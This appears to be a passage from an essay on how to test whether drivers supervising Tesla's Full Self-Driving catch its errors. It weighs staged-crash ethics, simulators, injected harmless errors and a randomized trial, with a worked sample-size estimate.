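### Ethical and practical limits

Researchers can't tell participants exactly what will happen without ruining the test, but they can warn them that the car makes mistakes, that it may fail to detect an obstacle, and that the driver is responsible for avoiding a crash. The trained drivers on the Volvo track knew all of this, and many still crashed. An ethics committee would probably also expect a low enough speed, a researcher in the car with a brake pedal, and a full explanation afterwards. Some participants may still be upset to learn that they would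 have hit someone.

The test can't take place in ordinary traffic, because other road users haven't agreed to take part. But a driver on a closed road could be more alert because she knows she is in an experiment, and less willing to intervene because she knows a crash there probably won't hurt anyone. Comparing her gaze on the track with her gaze during ordinary trips would show whether she was watching the road more than usual, but not whether she was more ready to brake.

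Cost is a weaker objection, because three hundred one-hour drives would add little to a programme that already included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 ride-alongs. Making the car fail on command would be harder, because researchers would need Tesla's help to change the software. A regulator could make this help a condition of approval. The regulator would also have to decide which software updates are large enough to require a new test.

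### Alternatives to a staged crash

A simulator is the safest alternative, and researchers can use it to show each driver a pedestrian or a lorry instead of a foam car. It works best for comparing two displays or warning systems, because any lack of realism affects both. It is less reliable for estimating how often people would miss an error on a real road.

Another option is to test drivers by introducing harmless errors on ordinary trips. Airport security tests X-ray screeners this way, using software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. A car could briefly show the wrong speed limit, or signal for an exit that isn't on the route and then cancel. This would measure whether drivers notice small errors during months of normal use, but not whether they can prevent a crash. It might also teach them to expect false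 errors and respond more slowly to real ones.

The review of ordinary driving described earlier wouldn't require staging anything. Tesla's cars already cover the millions of miles the review needs, and the company already has people who label video. For the results to be credible, an independent group would have to choose the sample and check the labels.

Tesla could run a randomized trial to test whether offering FSD prevents crashes. It could offer free access to a randomly chosen half of a large group of owners, then count all serious crashes in both halves, whether or not FSD was on. The two halves would have similar cars, roads and drivers, so the comparison would avoid most of the problems with Tesla's current figures.

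If cars in the group normally had one serious crash per million miles, each half would need to drive about 350 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. At 12,000 miles a year per car, that would take about 30,000 cars in each half a year. If owners used FSD for only half of their miles, it would have to cut crashes on those miles by 40% to cut them by 20% overall. The trial would show whether giving people a car to supervise leads to fewer crashes than letting them drive it themselves, but it wouldn't measure the drivers' miss rate.
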